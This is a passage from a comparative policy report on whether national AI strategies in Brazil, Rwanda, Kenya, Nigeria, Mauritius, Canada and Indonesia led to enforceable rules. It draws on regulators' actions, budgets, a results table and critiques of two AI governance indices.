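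The stalled bill may have had more influence than the strategy. The Senate passed the bill, which sorts AI systems by risk, ten weeks before the council approved a resolution based on the same idea. This evidence is only suggestive, because both could have taken the idea from the EU's AI Act, and the council held its hearings before the Senate vote. If the bill did influence the council, it would show that a bill can affect practice without becoming law, because a body that expects a bill to pass will want its own rules to fit.

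The electoral court's immediate problem was the approaching election. In December 2023, a faked recording of the mayor of Manaus insulting teachers circulated in the city, and the federal police investigated. The court had been fighting false information online since well before then, and in 2022 it had given itself wider powers to order content removed. It had to update its instructions for 2024 anyway, and it would have been odd to leave out cloned voices.

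The link to the strategy is hardest to find in medicine. The council's official text goes directly from its powers under the 1957 law to the rules, and the closest forerunner is the regional resolution that the council had revoked. International principles more clearly influenced the bar association's recommendation, which cites UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a UN resolution of March 2024. It is also the only one of these professional texts that a person can ignore without penalty.

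EBIA may have helped familiarize officials with terms such as transparency and human oversight. But each of the three bodies had its own legal mandate and its own problem to solve, and would very probably have made similar rules without EBIA.

### Speed and gaps

The electoral court went from hearings to a binding rule in about a month, and the courts' council did so in less than five months. The general AI bill has taken three and a half years so far. Sector bodies could also revise their own rules. The electoral court did so after one election, and the courts' council replaced a text that ChatGPT had made outdated. Changing a statute written in 2020 would have required another act of Congress.

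The electoral judges could act quickly because only a handful of them had to agree. A similar rule would take months of bargaining among 513 deputies, some of whom have to campaign under it. The main objection to this route is that the judges are unelected. They barred candidates from cloning even their own voices, and a ban with such an effect on political speech would normally be a matter for Congress.

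Coverage is uneven because only some fields already had a body with the power and the will to act. A judge must check an AI's draft in a defendant's case, and a doctor must answer for a patient's diagnosis when AI is used. A job applicant rejected by software has to rely on the general data protection law of 2018, which lets her ask for a review of a decision that a machine made alone but does not guarantee that a person will carry it out. Discrimination in hiring is illegal, but no employment authority requires companies to test their software for it, and an applicant is unlikely to discover a pattern from a single rejection. A borrower refused by a credit model is in much the same position.

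The data protection authority can fill some of these gaps. In July 2024 it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it did not comply. The authority lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. But because its powers concern personal data, the authority could not have acted the same way against a model that was inaccurate or easy to misuse.

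Congress has started to address parts of the problem in separate bills. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Another bill would set rules for AI in the public sector, where no equivalent of the courts' council oversees an agency that uses AI to check benefit claims. Like PL 2338, both bills still have to pass Congress.

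## Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and Mauritius: strategies with and without an enforcing body

Brazil's electoral court and medical council could make AI rules quickly because they already had legal powers. The AI strategies of Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and Mauritius mostly rely on ministries or new coordinating bodies, which cannot penalise a firm. The rules that regulators there can enforce today come mainly from data protection law and financial licensing.

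| | Rwanda | Kenya | Nigeria | Mauritius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | National AI Policy, 2023 | National AI Strategy 2025–2030 | National AI Strategy, 2025 | AI Strategy, 2018 |
| Main aims | Skills, AI adoption, ethical guidelines | Infrastructure, data, research | Infrastructure, adoption, responsible AI | AI in priority industries, including fintech |
| Body meant to act | Responsible AI Office, then a National AI Agency | ICT ministry | Digital economy ministry and its agencies | A proposed AI council |
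| That body's power over firms | Unclear | None specific to AI | None specific to AI in the strategy | None in the strategy |
| Money | $1.2 million of $76.5 million in 2023; more from donors since | Costed at KSh 152 billion; no dedicated line in the 2026/27 budget | Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy | Ordinary programme budgets |
| Enforceable today | Data protection law | Data protection law; licensing of digital lenders | Data protection law and a 2025 directive; registration of robo-advisers | Licensing of AI-enabled investment advice; data protection law |

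In each country, the data protection statute predates the AI strategy. Mauritius passed its current statute in 2017, Kenya in 2019, Rwanda in 2021 and Nigeria in 2023. The strategies therefore cannot have created the powers these statutes give regulators, although they may have influenced how regulators use them.

### Rwanda's office and its successor

Rwanda's cabinet approved the country's AI policy in April 2023. About 70 percent of its substantive content concerns skills, according to Moses Mugisha, the head of a law students' forum, in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). He defends that emphasis, arguing that a regulator who does not understand a model cannot judge whether it meets a standard. But he points out that the policy's five ethical principles are not legal duties.

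Rwanda's government planned to put a Responsible AI Office in charge within the first year. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation wrote in *The National AI Policy* (2023) that the office would sit inside the ministry, coordinate other institutions, promote responsible AI and monitor progress. The ministry did not propose giving the office power to inspect or fine companies.

Accounts differ on whether the office ever opened. In June 2024 a ministry technologist told The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, that the ministry had established an AI office. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Responsible AI Office had yet to open. But in June 2026, iAfrica wrote that a new national agency was taking over the responsibilities of an AI Office within the ministry. The most likely explanation is that the ministry had a small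 AI team but never built the office described in the policy. This hardly matters for companies, because even a fully staffed office would only have had the power to coordinate.

Rwanda's cabinet approved the new National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, told The New Times that it would address slow implementation, limited access to data, insufficient computing infrastructure, and the difficulty of attracting talent and investment. She did not list enforcement, although the agency's mandate includes ethics and safety. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October to run operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The agency could still gain legal powers, because the cabinet left its governance, staffing and funding to later regulations and possibly legislation, according to Capmad's *Rwanda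 creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*.

In 2023 The New Times reported that Rwanda's AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, and that at least $1.2 million of that, less than 2 percent, was already funded or budgeted. Donors have since provided much more than the $1.2 million usually cited. The Gates Foundation initially committed $7.5 million to an AI Scaling Hub, and the hub's funding later more than doubled to 25 billion francs (about $17 million), according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn*. But this money adds little to enforcement, because the hub helps startups build AI tools and does not inspect those tools.

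Rwanda's binding rules come from its 2021 data protection law. According to the OECD's policy database, the law includes a right "not to be subject to a decision based on automated processing". The National Cyber Security Authority enforces the law and can fine a company up to 1 percent of its global turnover. The AI policy comes closest to enforcement in its plan to register cloud providers with the authority and audit their compliance, which also relies on the data protection law.

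Data protection law does not cover physical danger well. Mugisha gives the example of cars with autonomous-driving features, which dealers already import and sell in Rwanda although nobody has certified those features for use there. If a driver turned them on and the car injured a pedestrian, it would be unclear who was liable. The AI policy does not settle that question, and the data protection authority has no reason to.

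### Kenya's strategy and its budget

Kenya's government estimated that its AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Kimumwe, writing for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, notes that most African governments provide no such estimate. He reviewed Kenya's 2026/27 budget and found no dedicated allocation for the strategy. The ICT sector received 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online.

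Spread evenly, the strategy's cost would be 30.4 billion shillings a year, and the whole ICT allocation would cover little more than a quarter of that. Some of the ICT allocation does support the strategy, even without a dedicated budget line, because AI services need internet connections and trained staff. But the strategy's cost estimate doesn't provide money to hire people to test AI systems.

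The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of enforcement, because most of an AI strategy is infrastructure, research and training, which are expensive. A unit of 20 people to examine lenders' models would cost a tiny fraction of 152 billion shillings, and Kenya could afford one without funding the rest of the strategy.

### A bill that may have to wait for a policy

Kenya came closer than the other three to creating a dedicated AI regulator. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) records that the Senate published the Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 February and gave it a first reading on 2 April. Senator Karen Nyamu was its sole sponsor. iAfrica reports that about two weeks before publication, the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

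The bill would create an AI Commissioner who could register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the law. An AI Authority would set standards and run supervised trials for startups, and a committee would advise the government. Fines could reach 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of annual turnover, and some offences, including harmful deepfakes, would carry up to two years in prison.

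In October the Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill because it considered the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, found the concern reasonable, since many Kenyan AI companies are startups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins. But the flat fine was less of a change than it seems, because Kenya's data protection commissioner can already fine a company up to 5 million shillings or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is lower. The new burden would come mainly from turnover-based fines, registration and audits.

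A further reason emerged on 4 December, when Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that a committee wanted AI legislation to wait for a national policy. Like Kenya's existing national strategy, a policy would not create duties for firms. It could still be useful if the government used it to assign responsibilities, because the bill would create three bodies while the existing strategy has no budget line of its own. But there is no obvious reason why senators could not assign those responsibilities in the bill itself.

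The committee's view is only a recommendation, so the Senate could still take up the bill. The parliamentary monitor Mzalendo lists it at the second reading stage in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*. If senators follow the recommendation, the lack of a non-binding document will delay binding legislation.

### Kenya's data commissioner and central bank

Two existing authorities have moved faster. In July 2026 the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner published its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The note is guidance on the outcome scale, but the commissioner can penalise breaches of the underlying Data Protection Act, and has done so. In 2023 the commissioner fined a digital lender, Mulla Pride, almost 3 million shillings (about $20,000) after it used contact details obtained from third parties to send people threatening messages. That case concerned debt collection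 rather than a model, but it shows that the commissioner is willing to act against the companies most likely to use automated credit scoring.

The Central Bank of Kenya (2025) surveyed the use of AI by the institutions it regulates to inform its policy. Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows* reports that 67 percent were at an early stage, either only aware of AI or running limited pilots. Yet Kenya's Business Today reported that 93 percent had asked the central bank for formal guidance, and that the bank was finalising a guidance note. The note would be the first of its kind for the country's financial sector. The central bank has also warned banks against using AI to approve or reject loans (Ngugi, *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans*, The Standard).

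Such statements can influence banks and digital lenders because the central bank licenses both. As in Singapore, a lender that ignores them risks closer inspection even if it breaks no rule. A guidance note would also reach most lenders before they had built many systems, which would be cheaper than having them redesign those systems later.

At least some lenders want more than guidance. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of digital lenders, asked in an opinion piece (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026) for rules within 12 months and for the central bank to lead on AI in finance. Under his proposal, lenders would keep a register of models with a named owner for each, give reasons for automated refusals, and offer human review on request. Strict requirements would apply only to opaque and autonomous systems, not to a three-variable scorecard that a supervisor can read in an afternoon.

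Mutiso writes that Kenya's 256 licensed digital lenders have made 8.37 million loans worth over 150 billion shillings, and used models to make the lending decisions. This is compatible with the central bank's survey, because many of those models are probably simple formulas that few people would call AI. He also admits to a commercial motive. Licensed lenders have already paid to meet a standard, and a higher one would make it harder for others to compete with them.

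His better argument comes from experience. Credit bureaus blacklisted millions of Kenyans over mobile loans, many smaller than 500 shillings (about $4). Mass removals from the lists and years of distrust followed, which the industry might have avoided if it had been able to explain its scores.

### Nigeria's directive

Nigeria finalized its AI strategy in September 2025, after a draft in August 2024. It combines plans for infrastructure and adoption with sections on responsible development and governance.

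The Nigeria Data Protection Commission had issued binding requirements six months earlier. Its General Application and Implementation Directive of March 2025, which took effect that September, explains how firms must comply with the 2023 data protection statute and covers AI and other emerging technologies. A company that uses AI to process personal data has to consider privacy when it designs the system, assess the risks to the people concerned and keep monitoring the results. For instance, a hospital that wants software to predict which patients will miss appointments should work out beforehand what data the software needs and what happens to patients it wrongly marks as unreliable.

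The directive is enforceable because the statute lets the commission fine the most important data users up to 2 percent of their annual gross revenue or 10 million naira (about $7,000), whichever is greater. In July 2025 the commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira (about $500,000) over its handling of customers' data. Earlier that year it fined Meta $32.8 million in a case about behavioural advertising, which the two sides settled in October.

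These cases put the data protection statute at the top of the outcome scale, but they don't show how the commission will apply the new provisions on AI. A missing consent form is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, because an examiner has to know what a good assessment of a machine-learning system looks like before judging one inadequate.

The financial regulators have covered narrower uses. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules for robo-advisers, services that recommend investments through algorithms with little or no human involvement. These services must register with the commission. In May 2025 the central bank proposed standards for the automated systems, including AI, that banks use to detect money laundering.

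None of this required the strategy, because the robo-advice rules came four years before it and the data commission was carrying out its own statute. The strategy's 2024 draft may have encouraged the commission to mention AI explicitly, but a 2025 data protection directive would almost certainly have done so anyway. Legislators have considered a digital economy bill with powers over high-risk AI, but the commission can enforce its directive without the bill.

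### Mauritius licenses automated advice

Mauritius published its AI strategy in November 2018, before the other three. A working group recommended using AI in several industries, including financial technology, and proposed a national council to promote the work. In 2021 parliament created a council for emerging technologies by statute, but its role was also promotional. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists an update to the strategy as planned for 2026.

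The Financial Services Commission acted more directly in 2021, issuing rules under its existing statute that created a separate licence for "robotic and artificial intelligence enabled advisory services". The licence covers investment advice that a computer program or algorithm provides with limited human intervention. A firm needs the commission's approval before offering such advice, and offering a financial service without the required licence is an offence.

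This makes the rule stronger in form than Singapore's guidelines of 2026, and stricter on timing than India's liability clause for securities firms, which applies once a broker uses the tool. Before the first client receives advice, the Mauritian commission can ask who built the algorithm and who supervises it. It can also attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it later. But the rule is very narrow. A Mauritian bank that uses a model to refuse a loan does not need this licence, because a refusal is not investment advice.

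The rule's practical effect is hard to judge because it is unclear how many firms have taken out the licence. Few companies would build such a service just for a country of about 1.3 million people, so a low number would not prove that the rule had failed. It would mean, however, that the commission has had little practice supervising algorithms.

Of the binding rules in these four countries, Mauritius's licence for automated advice is the most plausibly linked to an AI strategy. It deals specifically with AI and came three years after a strategy that named financial technology as a priority. But the commission could well have created the licence without the strategy, because it was creating licences for many new financial services in those years, including the custody of digital assets in 2019 and crowdfunding in 2021. Mauritius also competes for international financial business, and foreign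 firms can be sure their activity is legal there if they have a licence for it.

### What a refused borrower can do

In all four countries, data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions, such as an app's refusal of a market trader's loan application.

Kenya's statute requires a lender to tell a loan applicant in writing when it has made a decision solely by automated means. The applicant can then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. In Nigeria, a lender can rely on an exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but it must still let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the result. An applicant whom the lender ignores can complain to the data protection authority without hiring a lawyer.

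These rights have two weaknesses. The first is the word "solely", because a lender could have a clerk confirm every refusal and argue that a person made the decisions. Regulators can reject that argument if the clerk has no real influence, but they have to investigate to find out.

The other weakness is that she can challenge only her own refusal. A second look at her file will not show whether the lender approves far fewer applications from one group than from another. A central bank is better placed to find such a pattern because it can ask for figures on every applicant. Guidance from Kenya's central bank could therefore add something that the data protection commissioner cannot easily provide.

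### Can these governments enforce AI laws?

Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants now at the University of Melbourne, argue that developing countries are copying the form of European AI regulation without the institutions behind it. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, but the country's major government databases cannot exchange data. New agencies typically start with officials on loan from other ministries, most of whom know little about machine learning. Even in the EU, where the AI Office has about 140 staff, only eight of 27 member states had formally designated their national enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

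Chowdhury and Das also argue that an unenforceable framework does harm because it leads citizens to believe they have protection when they don't. A trader who believes that Rwanda's principle of justice covers her loan may waste months before learning that it isn't binding. They want governments to act now, and recommend one well-funded regulator with real authority, databases that work together, training for civil servants, and a focus on two or three sectors.

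Zimbabwe's president launched an AI strategy in March 2026 that names a National Digital Regulatory Committee as the future AI regulator. African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* explains that no act of parliament backs the committee and that the strategy has no implementation budget. A company could therefore ignore any fine the committee imposed. The enforceable law is the Cyber and Data Protection Act, in force since March 2022, but there has been little visible enforcement of it.

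Most of the texts that Chowdhury and Das discuss are policies and strategies, although their article's title suggests laws. Rwanda has no AI law to enforce, and Kenya's bill is still before the Senate, where a committee rejected it partly over worries about its burden. It is more accurate to criticize governments for announcing principles and bodies without giving anyone the power to act on them than for failing to enforce AI laws.

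After a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with officials from 12 African countries, the OECD concluded that a government does not need a new AI law or regulator to begin regulating AI. Most of these countries already have laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity, as well as rules for particular sectors. The OECD argues that where capacity is limited, strengthening the enforcement of these laws may work better than creating new institutions.

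Nigeria provides the best evidence for this view. Besides the data commission's fines, the country's consumer protection authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024, partly over its use of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following year. Existing regulators can therefore win cases against even the world's largest companies. Unlike new AI offices, they can also raise money from the firms they supervise. Nigeria's data commission charges important data users for registration, and the Mauritian financial regulator charges licence fees, so neither depends entirely on the budget for an AI strategy.

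Kimumwe is less optimistic about the existing authorities. He writes that many African data protection bodies lack clear funding and independence, and that some answer to political appointees instead of parliament. He wants countries to work towards specific AI laws. The OECD also acknowledges that existing regulators have limited technical ability to assess AI.

The OECD's approach is more convincing as a first step, because a data authority that cannot investigate a lender's use of contact lists will not be able to audit its credit model. Zimbabwe's record shows that a data protection act alone is not enough, but a new AI act would have the same weakness. Kimumwe is right about the longer term, because data protection law does little for a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car, or for a patient whose diagnosis is wrong even though the hospital handled her data perfectly. Transport or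 health regulators are responsible for some of those gaps, and others may need a new statute.

### Donors and foreign companies

Foreign organisations helped write several of these strategies. Rwanda's ICT ministry and its utilities regulator developed the 2023 policy with support from the German development agency GIZ, Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and The Future Society, an international non-profit. Kimumwe warns that drafters in many developing countries adopt foreign models with little consultation, and that the results can be hard to apply locally. Rwanda's ministry did consult, and reports that more than 120 people took part in eight workshops, along with surveys and interviews.

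The larger problem may be that donors prefer to fund strategies and pilot projects over inspectorates. A strategy takes a year or two to write, and a pilot project produces results to present at a conference. An inspectorate needs salaries for decades, and a government may not want a foreign donor to fund officials who can fine companies. Rwanda's hub received more than ten times as much as the government had secured for the whole AI policy in 2023, but its purpose is to put more AI into use. If money for supervision doesn't grow as well, donors could widen the gap between the number of AI systems in use and the number the state can check.

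Companies have a more direct interest. Chowdhury and Das write that a Google report, which recommended that governments adopt cloud services first, guided Nigeria's strategy, and that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development. Google sells cloud services, so it has a conflict of interest. This evidence concerns the strategy, not the data protection directive, which a different body issued under its own statute. The risk to enforcement is less direct, in that a government that stores its records with one foreign company will find it harder to threaten that company with suspension.

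Foreign rules can also help a regulator with few staff. Mutiso suggests that Kenyan lenders ask vendors for documents they have already prepared for European customers: a description of the training data, error rates by customer group, evidence of bias testing and a log that an outsider can read. A small lender could never produce these itself, and the central bank could ask to see them without writing its own technical standard. Mutiso wrote in September that the EU's requirements for credit scoring had taken effect in August, but according to African Law Matters, the EU had agreed in May to postpone certain obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027. Some vendors may therefore not have the documents ready when Kenyan lenders ask.

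## Which routes worked and under what conditions

Of the 16 AI texts in the table, 12 became at least a supervisory expectation, and the drafters of all 12 can also enforce them. The years are counted from the strategy, principles or (for Colorado) statute whose date is in brackets. They show only elapsed time, since most of those documents contributed little to the rule that followed. "Ordinary" means a body seems to have done the work within its normal budget.

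| Text | Route | Existing powers | Drafter can enforce | Duty or deadline | Money | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Ordinary | 8 (from 2018) | Supervisory expectation |
| UK: SS1/23 on bank models | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Ordinary | 5 (from 2018) | Supervisory expectation |
| UK: white paper principles | Central principles for regulators | Yes | No | Dates, but no duty | £10 million for regulators | No rule in almost 4 (from 2023) | Guidance |
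| US: federal agency plans | Central order | Mostly | No | Both | None of its own | No rule in almost 8 (from 2019) | Statement |
| US: insurance bulletin | Joint text, adopted state by state | Yes | Yes, each state | None | Ordinary | 3 (from 2020) | Supervisory expectation |
| Colorado: insurance regulation | Statute naming a regulator | Partly new | Yes | Duty | Unclear | 2 (from 2021) | Binding rule |
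| China: algorithm rules | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | State targets for 2020 and 2025 | Unclear | 5 (from 2017) | Enforced rule |
| India: RBI guidance | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Ordinary | 6 (from 2021) | Supervisory expectation |
| India: SEBI clause | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Ordinary | 4 (from 2021) | Binding rule |
| Brazil: court resolutions | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Ordinary | Rule came first | Binding rule |
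| Brazil: election rules | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | 5 March of election year | Ordinary | 3 (from 2021) | Enforced rule |
| Brazil: medical resolution | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Ordinary | 5 (from 2021) | Binding rule |
| Rwanda: AI policy | Central strategy | None for the AI office | No | Office due within a year | $1.2 million of $76.5 million in 2023 | No rule in almost 4 (from 2023) | Statement |
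| Kenya: AI strategy | Central strategy | None specific to AI | No | None | No budget line | No rule in almost 2 (from 2025) | Statement |
| Nigeria: data directive | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Partly fees | Under 1 (from 2024 draft) | Binding rule |
| Mauritius: automated advice licence | Regulator's own drafting | Yes | Yes | None | Partly fees | 3 (from 2018) | Binding rule |

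The differences between the rows are more useful than the success rate, which means little because regulators that did nothing about AI left few documents to compare.

### What the enforceable texts have in common

The four texts that stopped at statement or guidance all came from central government bodies that could not penalise a firm for ignoring them. The law partly explains this pattern, since normally only a body with rule-making powers can issue a rule. But many regulators had these powers and could have turned the central texts into rules. Mauritius's licence for automated advice is an uncertain example of this.

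A regulator that can write and enforce its own rules may still choose not to. The UK's FCA has these powers but has only given examples of good and poor practice. US bank regulators wrote their model risk guidance in 2011, and 15 years later told banks that examiners would no longer criticise departures from it.

Eleven of the 12 successful texts rest on powers that their authors already had. The exception is the Colorado insurance commissioner's text, because the legislature first passed a statute on insurers' use of external data. Existing powers seem close to a precondition, but they predict little on their own, since several of the US departments that never published a plan had them too.

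Deadlines worked when someone was going to follow up on the result, as with the 2023 US order on AI and the British MPs' demand for FCA guidance. The 2019 US order lacked that follow-up. China is an exception. Its ministries answer to the State Council, whose plan called for quick legislation on self-driving cars, but a national bill took nine years to reach the legislature.

The size of a strategy's budget had no visible relation to whether it led to enforceable rules. Brazil's AI plan and Kenya's strategy both have large budgets, but neither produced a rule for firms. Writing a rule costs little, so money probably matters more afterwards, when a regulator has to hire people who can examine a model. Most of these rules are too new to show whether regulators have hired such people.

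The four regulators that began with principles of their own all ended up with supervisory expectations: Singapore's MAS, the UK's PRA, the US insurance commissioners and India's RBI (through its committee). Most of the bodies that made binding rules went more or less directly to the rule. But starting with principles may not have caused this difference. The four supervisors inspect firms continuously and can put pressure on them without a binding rule. They also wanted firms to build a whole system of risk management, and it is hard to define such a system precisely enough to punish firms for not having one. Most of the binding rules are narrower, such as Brazil's ban on cloned voices in campaigns.

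Narrow rules were also quicker to make. Brazil's electoral court and India's securities regulator each had a specific problem to address and took a few months at most. MAS had no comparable trigger in 2018 and took eight years.

### Canada as a test

These patterns come from the cases they describe, so they need testing on other countries. If they hold in Canada and Indonesia, central bodies without powers over firms will have achieved little there, existing regulators will have acted in their own fields, and bank supervisors will have chosen expectations over binding rules.

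Canada launched a national AI strategy in 2017, but the government did not introduce a general AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, until 2022. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, ending the session. In Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, a lawyer recalls that companies feared the bill might be even more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. The national strategy of June 2026 does not appear to include a replacement.

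The Canadian government has turned to narrower bills. Within two weeks, it introduced the strategy, a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Its proposals also cover chatbots, with measures against harmful content and protocols for users in crisis (Global News, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). In October, the responsible minister, Marc Miller, still had no timeline for the planned digital regulator (Global News, *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*).

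Federal departments, by contrast, have had binding rules since 2019. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must assess a system's impact before using it to make or support decisions about people, and must publish the result. If the system could seriously affect someone's rights or livelihood, a person has to take part in the decision. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued the directive and can enforce it. The directive predates the public service's own AI strategy, which the government launched on 4 March 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent developments on AI in federal government institutions* (2025), so the strategy did not prompt it.

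The directive shows that a central body can make binding AI rules for the parts of the state it manages, but it cannot bind a private lender in the same way.

*Guideline E-23* (2025) is the important text for lenders. It comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. From 1 May 2027, OSFI will expect all of them to keep an inventory of their models and rate each model's risk, much as the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Reserve Bank of India do. Institutions can leave models with negligible risk off the inventory.

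Companies won some changes in the consultation. According to the letter that accompanied OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, they objected to a 12-month transition and asked for three years. OSFI gave them what its *Backgrounder* calls an 18-month transition, and it dropped its proposal to include pension plans. Companies also pointed out that some vendors refuse to share documentation, but OSFI made no exception and left each institution to obtain what it needs.

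Guideline E-23 fits the account well. OSFI, an existing supervisor, wrote it as principles and expectations, and went ahead even though the general bill had died. The guideline extends a 2017 one for banks and other deposit-taking institutions. OSFI says it widened the scope because the use and complexity of models are growing. The national strategy may have helped Canadian AI research, but there is no sign that it led to E-23.

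### Indonesia as a test

Indonesia's 2020 strategy covers five sectors and runs until 2045. It called for an AI ethics council, which still did not exist in April 2026, according to Chowdhury and Das. They describe a similar delay in Ghana, where the cabinet took more than two years to approve a strategy launched in October 2023, and the promised Responsible AI Office has not been set up either.

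In 2023, Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK), which supervises banks, insurers and financial technology companies, joined industry associations in issuing a code of ethics for AI in financial technology. In April 2025 it published guidance on AI governance for banks. Neither text carries its own penalties, but OJK also has binding rules on banks' information technology, and an examiner who finds a badly run AI system at a bank can still act under those.

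The first two predictions held in Indonesia. The third held only in part, because OJK's texts seem closer to guidance than to the detailed expectations of Singapore or Canada. Other fields had no comparable regulator. Chowdhury and Das write that in 2024 Indonesia introduced facial recognition for law enforcement without any legal framework and had a major breach of its National Data Centre.

In both countries, the regulator that acted was a financial supervisor, so the results are weak evidence about fields such as medicine or employment.

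### The Global Index on Responsible AI

Two international indices cover far more countries, although neither measures enforcement directly. The larger one, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assessed 135 countries using evidence up to September 2025. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the index found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases overall and 45 percent in the Global South, its term for developing economies.

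To produce these figures, a researcher in each country looked for national laws, policies, strategies and guidelines on 17 topics, such as fairness, children's rights and public procurement, and then for government projects that put each framework into practice. Each country-topic pair is one case, and it counts as implemented if it has at least one such project.

Such a project often has nothing to do with enforcement. Adams and colleagues found training courses or workshops in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in only 28 and monitoring and evaluation systems in 22. Brazil is one of 15 countries they credit with both a policy and a project on public procurement of AI. The policy is the national strategy, which creates no duties for firms. The project is an online platform that helps agencies buy AI and provides no basis for fines.

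The African results show the same problem. According to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026), the implementation rate across 39 African countries was about 66 percent for frameworks on labour and skills, but only about 20 percent for those on ethics and sustainability. A ministry can implement a skills policy by running a course, but implementing a fairness principle requires someone to examine decisions and tell a company or agency that it got them wrong. The 55 percent figure therefore probably overstates enforcement considerably.

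The scoring also gives little credit to the routes that worked best in the table. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a framework can earn up to 16 points on each topic, but binding status adds only one point for the higher-ranking types of document. A sector rule also misses the extra point given to frameworks that apply across sectors. If a country's only framework on a topic binds just the state or just private actors, it usually gets half marks. The index leaves out rules made by US states, including Colorado's.

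The resulting ranking differs from the outcome scale. Nigeria scores 45.9 out of 100, slightly ahead of Singapore at 45.2 and China at 43.6, although China has the longest record of the three in enforcing AI rules. The United Kingdom ranks seventh in the world, even though its regulators have no duty to apply its principles. The difference arises because the index is about human rights, so it also covers civil society and the rule of law, and it deducts points when a government uses AI in ways that threaten rights. Adeleke and colleagues caution that the index does not assess whether the measures work.

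Where a framework existed, it was binding in 22 percent of cases in the Global South and 58 percent in developed countries. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a topic gained enforceable coverage between the first edition in 2024 and the second. The EU's AI Act and other EU regulations account for 51 of them. The other 25 are spread across the rest of the world and every other kind of law, which suggests that countries have rarely moved from principles to binding rules.

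### The AGILE Index

The second index, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer countries, scoring 40 on 43 indicators. All 40 have a national AI strategy, so the index cannot show what difference a strategy makes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, which will make it even harder to compare countries with and without a strategy.

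High-income countries average 58 out of 100 on governance instruments, such as strategies and laws, while middle-income countries average 38. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on governance effectiveness, averaging 46 compared with 43. But the index's effectiveness score mostly covers public attitudes to AI, women's share of AI research, open models and datasets, and academic publications, so a country whose public is enthusiastic about AI can score well even if its regulators have never inspected an AI system.

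Its scores for legislation are just as rough. A country gets 100 points for a general AI law in force and 50 for a published draft, even if the bill has been stuck in parliament for years. Zeng and colleagues gave South Korea 50 because its law had passed but not yet taken effect, and Indonesia zero because it had no public draft. On a separate indicator, a country gets full marks for one law on a specific use of AI, such as self-driving cars, however narrow the law is.

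Chowdhury and Das draw more from the index than its averages support. They cite it for a gap of more than 40 percentage points between high- and middle-income countries in their ability to implement regulation, but the averages for instruments differ by 20 points, and those for effectiveness slightly favour middle-income countries. The index's origin also matters, because its authors work mainly at institutes in Beijing, with funding from Chinese public programmes, and they rank China first. The United States fell to second place largely because Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

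Wealth probably helps with enforcement, but it explains the cases poorly. Overall scores rise with GDP per capita, so the pattern in the table could simply reflect rich countries having more administrators and therefore more AI rules. But India, Brazil and Nigeria all have binding AI rules in some fields, while the much richer US federal government failed to get most of its agencies to complete a form.

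### General AI laws in the EU and South Korea

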